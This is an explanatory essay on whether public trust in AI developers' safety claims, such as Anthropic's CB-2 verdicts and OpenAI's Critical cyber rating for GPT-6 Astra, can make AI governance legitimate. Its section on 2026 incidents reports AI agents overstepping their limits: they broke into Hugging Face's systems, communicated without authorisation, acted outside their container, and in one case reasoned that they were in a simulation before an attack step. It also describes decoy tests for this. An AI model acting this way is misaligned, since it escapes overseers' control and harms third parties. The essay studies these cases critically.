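# Public trust in AI developers' safety claims as a basis for legitimate governance

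## What does it mean to base AI governance on trust in developers?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish their conclusions. Hardly anyone outside the companies can repeat those tests. Some laws now apply to this process, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act, but the developers still do much of the testing and decide what the results mean. The public therefore has to take much of what it hears about AI's dangers on trust. Whether that trust can make AI governance legitimate is partly a question for social science, which can find out what people accept, and partly one for political philosophy, which is concerned with what they have good reason to accept.

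For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two slightly older models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, defines two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it held its judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

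A citizen who reads this has to judge it without a laboratory or access to the model with its safeguards removed, and she probably could not say which weaknesses ought to keep a model below CB-2. More disclosure helps her less than one might expect. In November 2026 Anthropic also placed a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2, after tests in which teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted these figures and agreed with the verdict, but asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, a reader can see that the scores rose but not how close the model came to CB-2.

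Anthropic's statement about CB-2 is a safety claim, meaning a developer's public statement about a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards or the developer's future conduct. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also claims that the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the November model, are at least as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The company's commitment to keep testing its models against catastrophic risk thresholds is a claim about future conduct.

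Developers' safety claims mostly reach the public through system cards, which are published with a model and report its tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. A system card builds on the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic tests for CB-1 and CB-2 under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

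The question of legitimacy applies to Anthropic even though it is a company and not a state, because developers write and enforce rules that affect people who never agreed to them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company had revised the threshold shortly before it announced that Opus 5.5 fell below it. Anthropic also enforces its rules. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, and in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) Anthropic invites organisations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 to apply for access. A biologist whose request Fable refuses has at least accepted the terms of service, unlike the people an engineered pathogen might reach, most of whom will never have heard of CB-2.

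### Accepted and justified legitimacy

Legitimacy has two senses, and conflating them confuses the whole subject. In the sociological sense, accepted legitimacy is the belief among the governed that power over them is rightfully exercised. The German sociologist Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on such a belief. People who obey only out of fear or for their own advantage do not hold it. This matters for AI because using Claude every day to save an hour does not show that a person thinks Anthropic has any right to decide which biology questions people may ask.

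Philosophers have usually asked instead what would make power rightful, regardless of what people believe about it. Some answer that the governed must have consented. Others look for a fair democratic procedure, or for reasons that every reasonable citizen could accept. Power that meets the correct standard, whichever it is, has justified legitimacy.

Imagine a mining town in which the company owns the only newspaper. The residents tell every pollster that the company runs the town well and is entitled to run it. All they know about the dust in the mine comes from the newspaper, which has never printed the company doctor's findings. The company has full accepted legitimacy. By most philosophical standards it lacks justified legitimacy, because the residents approved of it without the relevant facts and the company itself kept those facts from them. In the opposite case, an elected parliament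 sets up a competent mine inspectorate with proper powers, but half the town thinks the inspectors are frauds.

Like the mining company, AI developers supply much of what the public knows about the danger of their models. This does not imply that they hide anything. But a high approval rating would not settle the philosophical question of whether public trust makes governance legitimate, since the townspeople would have rated the mining company highly too.

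### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the outcome. Vulnerability is the important part, because a citizen doesn't need trust if nothing is at stake or if she could check the result herself. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the risky act that may follow.

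"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traces trust to three qualities that a person may see in the other party. Ability is competence in the relevant area. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond what self-interest would produce, and integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable. For Opus 5.5, ability is Anthropic's skill at working out whether a model could replace a rare weapons expert, which is a different skill from building a good model. Benevolence is whether the company cares about people who might be hurt by a release that earns it money. Integrity is whether it would have published its assessment if the result had been the opposite. A citizen could reasonably rate a developer high on one of these and low on another, and a single figure for "trust" would hide the difference.

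Mayer and colleagues modelled trust between two specific parties inside an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, and they criticised earlier writers for shifting between levels of analysis. They did not apply their definition to a whole population's trust in a company. A distinction they borrow from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann shows why doing so is difficult. Luhmann said that people trust when they recognise a risk and go ahead anyway, but have only confidence when they never consider the alternatives, like someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon. Many people who seem untroubled by AI developers may have only confidence, because they have never thought about the risk, and so they can hardly be said to have authorised anyone to take it.

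Reliance is weaker than trust. To rely on someone is to act on the expectation that they will behave in a certain way, for whatever reason. Mayer and colleagues make a similar point about predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict what he will do, so they will not make themselves vulnerable to him. Mayer and colleagues also note that people can cooperate without trust when an outside power would punish deceit, or when the other side's own motives lead it to act as they want. A citizen may expect Anthropic to keep weapons expertise out of its products because a disaster or a court would ruin the company. She is then relying on incentives and law, and her reliance would disappear if the incentives changed, however highly she thought of the people involved.

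Trustworthiness is a property of the trusted party, namely its competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matter. People can trust a party that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is, as in the example of the mining town and its inspectorate. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the other party's trustworthiness. We can test whether the citizen's trust is calibrated by asking how she would have responded had the facts been different. Suppose that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2 and Anthropic had denied it. If she would have believed the denial just as readily, her trust is not calibrated, even if it happens to be correct.

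Public trust in AI developers may be poorly calibrated because most citizens have very little information about any particular developer. Mayer and colleagues propose that people differ in their general propensity to trust, and that this propensity influences how far they trust a party they know nothing about yet. At the extremes, some people repeatedly trust in situations that most people would agree do not warrant it, which they call blind trust, while others refuse to trust whatever the circumstances. When citizens are asked whether they trust Anthropic or OpenAI, their answers may therefore reflect their temperament more than anything about the company.

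### Developer, checker and product

People who say they trust "AI" may mean any of three things. One is that they trust the developer to test honestly and act on the results.

Another possible object of trust is the body that checks the developer. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the announcement that an ordinary reader is most likely to see, Anthropic mentions testing by external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, though a reader might take its involvement as reassurance about weapons. It worked under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access for its capability tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed these terms itself and said that its work was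 not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. This candour is a reason to trust METR, but it is not evidence about CB-2. Trust in a checker thus depends partly on whether it examined the claim in question and how free it was to report what it found.

The remaining object of trust is the product. A programmer may trust Claude to find faults in her code after using it for a year, yet have no opinion on how Anthropic tests for weapons risks. Her trust in Claude may be well calibrated because she sees its mistakes, but she would not see a mistake in a weapons evaluation until it was too late. It is doubtful whether the 1995 definition covers trust in a product, because Mayer and colleagues restricted it to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. That description fits a company better than a tool, though some users may well perceive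 a chatbot that way. Either way, good experience with the product is not enough reason to believe the developer.

### Three versions of the thesis

The idea that public trust in developers' safety claims can support legitimate governance is really several ideas, and different evidence bears on each.

In the stability version, trust keeps governance stable because people who trust developers will keep accepting the arrangement when something goes wrong, while people who distrust them will not. This is a testable prediction about accepted legitimacy. It would count against the prediction if acceptance often collapsed after incidents in places where trust had been high, or if distrusted arrangements lasted for decades.

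Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, give a theoretical reason to take both possibilities seriously. They model trust in AI systems that public bodies use to make decisions. Each person's trust at the next step is a weighted mix of other people's current trust and their own initial trust, plus a term for the intensity of controversy. Controversy depends on past controversy and past trust, with a memory that fades over time. A matrix describes how a disturbance to trust and remembered controversy at one step affects them at the next. The disturbance dies away if every eigenvalue of that matrix is smaller than one in absolute value, and otherwise it generally grows.

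The matrix contains the strengths of the links between people, trust and controversy but not the level of trust, so a society with high trust can be fragile and one with low trust can be stable. This result follows from the choice of a linear model, in which stability never depends on the level. Lai and colleagues also say that the parameters still need to be estimated from data. Moreover, trust in a welfare office's algorithm is different from trust in the company that built it. Still, the model gives a reason not to assume that more trust must mean more stability.

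According to the rightfulness version, the public's trust in developers to judge what is safe gives them the right to judge it. This is a claim about justified legitimacy, so no survey could establish it. A single convincing case of trusted but wrongful power would count against it, and the mining town looks like one. A defender might reply that the residents' trust was defective, and that only informed or calibrated trust confers a right to govern. The reply is sensible, but it gives up the simple thesis, because the right to govern now depends on the quality of the trust rather than on its mere existence. Lai and colleagues also separate the two questions, warning that stability neither measures nor guarantees legitimacy.

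Under the more modest checking version, trust is enough only when someone competent is checking. The citizen need not understand CB-2 so long as a person or body with the skill, access and independence to test the claim does so on her behalf, and can impose consequences for a bad result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for something close to this. The journalist Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to carry out mandatory tests, with regulators who could block a release or even internal training. According to the same article, Anthropic acted without such a law when it raised its own safety standards and chose to postpone training its next model from November to January.

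Several findings would count against the checking version. Checkers might lack the access or independence that the argument assumes. Public trust might stay the same whatever the checkers reported, which would mean that it doesn't depend on the checks. Or it might be reasonable to trust a developer on its record alone, which would make the checks useful but not necessary. A democrat could also object that legitimate power must give citizens a way to find out for themselves whether their governors deserve obedience, and that even a flawless inspector doesn't provide one.

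## What safety claims do developers make, and how well have they held up?

How much a competent outsider could verify for the public depends on what the developer is claiming. Testing a claim about what a model can do requires access to the model with its safeguards off. Anyone with an account can test, to some extent, how well the safeguards work. Checking claims about the company's internal conduct requires its records. Checking a promise about future conduct requires little more than a copy of the original document and time to see whether the company does what it said.

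### Four kinds of claim

Developers usually give numbers with their claims about capability. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the company's system cards, reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Readers can compare the two figures, but they can't see the problems, and nobody else can run the test unless Anthropic shares them. Anthropic adds that METR's testing produced findings consistent with its own. Outside testers need time and skill as well as access, because a poorly run test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

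To support claims about safeguards, developers publish how often a model or filter resists attempts at misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra, though OpenAI runs further filters behind it. Outsiders can check these claims more easily than any other kind, because they can attack the product themselves. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks proves it, and users can't tell whether the same filters are running on other users' traffic.

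Anthropic admitted in its August Risk Report that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the traffic later without going back to the raw transcripts.

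Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search those transcripts. Most of the conversations it flagged came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The fault was in where the filters ran, so attacking the public product would not have revealed it, and every figure Anthropic had published about the filters' strength could have been accurate.

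Some safety claims concern a developer's internal conduct, such as where it runs its filters, who may use an unreleased model, and whether staff pass warnings upwards. The public gets the developer's own account of this conduct, with parts removed. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix in its February 2026 Risk Report. In another risk report, it said it removes text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Its technical employees can read the removed text, and it promises to show the text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions are appropriate. But Anthropic makes the initial judgment of how much the public would benefit.

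External reviewers with this sort of access can find things that ordinary readers would miss. The February report rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version, so it published both an original and an updated review, and recommended the original as its verdict on the text it first received. The risk may still have been very low, but a citizen who took the rating at face value was relying on an argument that a competent outsider had found inadequate.

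Developers' promises about the future are hard to rely on. Anyone can compare one version of a promise with the next, but a promise to stop work under certain conditions is tested only when those conditions arise, and a developer that wrote the promise alone can usually change it without anyone else's agreement.

### Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2

Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 is only as reliable as its judgment of Mythos 5.1, which had shown modest gains over Mythos 5 in automated tests. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had called its CB-2 judgment much less clear than for previous models, and had said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Opus 5.5 was roughly on par with Mythos 5.1, but because the judgment on Mythos 5 was already unclear, even small gains since then could have put the later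 models over the CB-2 threshold.

Anthropic judged that its stronger models fall below CB-2 and concluded that the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 therefore do too. It used only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 in this area. This saves experts' time and is reasonable if the stronger models really are below the line. But a mistake about Mythos 5.1 could undermine the verdicts on three later models.

The deciding evidence came from expert red-teamers, who found that the earlier weaknesses remained. Opus 5.5 struggled to generate new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that non-expert users failed to notice. Anthropic had listed weak ideas, poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration as weaknesses of Mythos 5.1. Only the difficulty with ideas clearly appears on both lists, so a reader of the summaries has to infer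 that Opus 5.5's strategic judgment is still poor. Here, unlike for AI research, Anthropic states no threshold, and it cites no outside body in support.

According to Anthropic, these weaknesses prevent the model from "substituting" for scarce human expertise, and the conclusion depends on that verb. Anthropic's policy used a different threshold earlier in the year. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, records that the old text focused on assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the test is instead whether a model could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Yet The Next Web reports that in August the company said its models may provide significant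 uplift to the relevant attackers and still do not meet the new threshold.

The errors that inexpert users failed to notice are good evidence that Opus 5.5 cannot replace an expert, since nobody would catch them without one. They are weaker evidence that it cannot help a team that already has an expert, who would catch many of them. The published findings therefore support Anthropic's verdict better under the new wording than they would have under the old.

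One fair defence of the new wording is that a search engine also helps experts, and if every useful research tool crossed the threshold, nobody could use the threshold to decide when to act.

Anthropic applied to Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards it already used for Fable 5, which restrict research that could be used for good or harm. This makes the finding about the model's capability less critical. If that finding is wrong, the public's protection depends on a different kind of safety claim, that the safeguards work.

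### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits of all severity levels. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

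On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold but did not specify which condition it met. OpenAI's plain-language explanation resembles the condition about finding unknown flaws, but with looser wording. It uses "well-protected systems" instead of "critical systems", and "without a person guiding each step" instead of "without human intervention".

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

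The results are striking, but a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts contributed. A strict reader might have withheld the rating based on the published evidence alone. OpenAI either knew more than it published or was unsure and gave the rating as a precaution.

Outsiders can check part of this. OpenAI said it was reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who can tell whether they are real. Claims about biological weapons are harder to confirm, because nobody can responsibly build a novel weapon to find out whether a model's advice works.

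Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and planned to give only a small group of testers its advanced cyber capabilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. An admission is more credible when it costs a company money, but this one also served as advertising, since a model that can break into a hardened browser is an impressive product that people who defend networks have good reason to want.

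The rating did not prevent the release either. In the same announcement, OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and two days later it launched the model with a *Safety overview* (2026). The claim about safeguards served the company's interest, so it needs separate evidence, and the company's admission about capability does not make it more credible.

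OpenAI did offer some evidence from a test based on a July incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and added decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about the risk of a repeat of the July incident, but weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

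Both companies had to rate a model that was close to a vaguely worded threshold. OpenAI was unsure and chose the more severe rating. Anthropic did the same at CB-1, which it applies to its recent models even though it finds it hard to say with full confidence that any model meets that threshold. It was also uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 met CB-2, but there it rated the model below the threshold.

### What the scorecards measure

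In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item required. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

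The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits their other numbers. Eleven of the 16 companies scored nothing and the best three met two of the three items, so the other two companies met at most one each. That makes 8 of a possible 48 points, or about 17%.

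Companies scored an average of 34.4% on outside reporting of security flaws, for which they had promised bounties. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. No company satisfied the item on helping citizens understand the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact, although the industry wants citizens to believe its claims on these subjects.

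A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and they have good reason to keep some details about model weights secret. Scores can also be too generous. Many companies scored full marks for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The White House had set up no system to monitor the commitments, and the researchers recommend that future commitments include disclosures that others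 can verify.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) looks more broadly at how much developers reveal about the making, properties and use of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first index in 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into taking part. Because the index measures disclosure rather than safety, a developer could score well by fully describing poor safeguards.

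The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. One of its sheets, *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), records which of seven developers had tested whether a model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Only Anthropic had an entry, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are each marked "None". In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The sheet gives Anthropic credit for running the trial, but with so few people in each group, it could easily miss a real effect, and any difference it found could be due to chance.

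All these scores draw heavily on what the companies publish. They can show that a developer has said little or left a promise undocumented, but they are a poor way to detect false statements. For example, Anthropic could have earned full marks for describing its biology filters during the months when they were not running on contractor traffic.

### Anthropic's changed pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, committing to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. The company hoped this would force it to treat the safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models, so that it would have to stop if they were not ready.

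Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and weakened the company's pledge to pause development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

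Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement of the new version. First, the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Second, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Third, it had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished.

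Anthropic also blamed the political climate, in which governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. It doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND. RAND had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

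The argument about impossible safeguards is a good reason not to promise them, but it doesn't justify carrying on without them, because the original policy was to stop if safeguards were missing. To justify carrying on, Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would do little good because less careful competitors would continue. Ambiguous test results don't support that argument. Anthropic says it responded to the ambiguity by adding the safeguards anyway, and that the ambiguity weakened its case for getting other companies and governments to act.

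Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals rather than hard commitments, and promised to grade its own progress. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the February and August 2026 reports fit that schedule.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on how one defines a breach. It announced the change, gave its reasons, and says that it acted before its models reached the higher levels, so a scorecard would show no breach. But a citizen who felt safer in 2023 because Anthropic had bound itself to stop has lost that assurance without being consulted. By 8 July Anthropic had moved on to version 3.4. A promise that a company can revise this freely is best read as a statement of its current intentions, though these can still be sincere. Anthropic later postponed training its next model to January, which shows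 that a developer may slow down even when no pledge requires it.

### How the 2026 incidents became public

Hugging Face reported its July break-in before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. In the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May and that nobody escalated the matter.

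According to a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Greg Casar (2026), the company began reviewing its own evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found and disclosed three similar incidents before the end of the month. The earliest had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. In one case, the model Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its environment was real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Casar sees nothing in Anthropic's account to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports his view, and it also suggests that one developer's disclosure can prompt another to check its own records.

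Casar had first written to Anthropic on 10 August, and it replied two weeks later. He complained that the reply did not fully answer most of his questions, including how often in the past year an Anthropic model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic had also declined to release its logs. It may have had good reason, since logs of an attack can help the next attacker, and by then it had committed to further investigation and an independent review by METR.

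But Anthropic had also assured Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents, and he objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. OpenAI makes the same kind of claim about the Hugging Face attack, based on its own retrospective testing. Both claims may be true, but they concern what would have happened under different conditions, and the companies hold the evidence for them.

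After the incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring, and it held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI had also been quick to disclose that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), having reached the conclusion only the night before.

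Developers also correct what they have published. On 22 September OpenAI noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added the model's results on the new versions. In June Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 card, which had rated the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions as "low" when the body of the document said "very low". Seven weeks later, after the incidents, it raised the rating to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but made the change because it had become less certain. The August report also corrected the company's February risk assessment, which had overlooked the contractor platforms.

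Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, had it review a draft of the August report, and published its criticisms. According to the review, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that it could have described in general terms. The company called the criticisms fair and said it would have addressed some of them before publication if it had had more time.

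A model's review of its own developer cannot replace an external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wrote that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time. A company can voluntarily disclose only the faults it has found, and Anthropic wrote that the contractor episode led it to expect an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

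## How is public trust in AI developers measured?

In August, Anthropic admitted that its biology filters had not run on contractor traffic for eleven months. The public could have taken the admission as a sign of honesty or carelessness. A survey could find out which, but the result would depend heavily on the question. King's College London's *Measuring trust in social surveys*, a briefing on how large international surveys measure trust, uses a formula from philosophy: A trusts B to do X. Here A is a member of the public, B is Anthropic, and X is telling the truth about what its models can do. Most survey questions about trust leave out X, and many about AI are also vague about B.

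### Single poll questions

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask about a thousand people a single question. Pollsters can do this cheaply and repeat it every month, but small differences in wording change what the question measures.

Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over the four days ending 20 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. This question is at least about the companies, but people who worry do not necessarily disbelieve them. Someone who accepts OpenAI's statement that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity has more reason to worry than someone who dismisses it as advertising. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were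 calling for a slowdown and more oversight, so some respondents may have worried because they believed the companies.

Other polls ask about a much larger group of firms. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether businesses are "doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI", and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports on whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. A respondent could be thinking of a bank with an irritating chatbot or an employer that uses software to reject job applicants, so her answer is weak evidence of how much she trusts Anthropic or OpenAI.

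Asking about a company's leader specifies more precisely who is being trusted, but it also brings in the leader's reputation. If a pollster asked whether people trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, some would answer based on his politics or interviews. A person could dislike him and still accept what OpenAI's testers publish.

According to a King's College London briefing, standard answer scales often group sceptics with people who think an institution behaves unethically, placing both at the untrusting end. The briefing also cites evidence that questions about "trust" and questions about "confidence" produce almost indistinguishable results. An ordinary poll therefore doesn't capture Luhmann's distinction between the two.

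### Scales built from several questions

Academic researchers usually combine several questions, because a single answer is noisy and trust has more than one part. Many ask about some version of ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues proposed. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, combined people's ratings of their agreement with three statements into a trust index. The statement for ability was "I believe that AI will produce output that is accurate", the one for benevolence was that AI would have a positive effect on most people, and the one for integrity was "I believe that AI will be safe and secure to use".

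They also measured how willing people were to rely on information from AI, depend on its decisions and share their feelings with it, and called this "willingness to adopt AI". Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so by their definition these questions come closer to measuring trust than the trust index does, because the index records reasons a person might have for trusting.

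All of these statements are about AI rather than the people who make it. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) has the same problem. Its benevolence statements include "This AI assistant has my best interests in mind", and its integrity statements include "This AI assistant is honest". Yet in the study's AI literacy quiz, the correct answer to who is primarily responsible for an AI system's ethical considerations is "human developers".

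A single scale can mix items about the product with items about its developer. The ten-item scale in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) begins with "The AI system is competent and effective in fact-checking claims". By the sixth item, people are rating whether the system "was developed with good intentions to do its best to help me". If researchers add up the answers, a person who finds the tool accurate but suspects its makers can get the same score as one who likes the makers but finds the tool unreliable. The programmer described earlier, who trusts Claude with her code and has no view on Anthropic's weapons tests, would have to guess at some items or answer them from her experience with the code.

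*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring trust in AI technology and trust in AI companies on separate scales. The company scale averages the answers to three questions. The first asks how far people trust AI companies, on a slider from 1 to 7. The other two ask whether they trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and whether they trust developers to be able to keep every version of an AI under control, now and in the future. For these two questions, the researchers counted "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7.

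Suppose one person puts the slider at 4 and answers "not sure" twice. Another also chooses 4, but is certain both that the companies put safety first and that they cannot control their models. Both people score 4, although the first may have no opinion and the second has a definite and alarming one.

People also may not distinguish between ability, benevolence and integrity. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) measured trust in a named AI brand with eleven statements, such as "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable". Models with two and three kinds of trust fitted the answers almost equally well. In the three-part model, benevolence and integrity had a correlation of 0.966, which was higher than the values measuring how strongly each was tied to its own statements (0.814 and 0.899). The researchers therefore merged the two and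 kept ability separate.

King's College London tested questions about governments and scientists and found that reliance, competence and expectations of good conduct were so closely correlated that the best measure was a single scale for each institution. By contrast, *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2023) treats these two kinds of trust as separate influences on whether people act on advice about risk.

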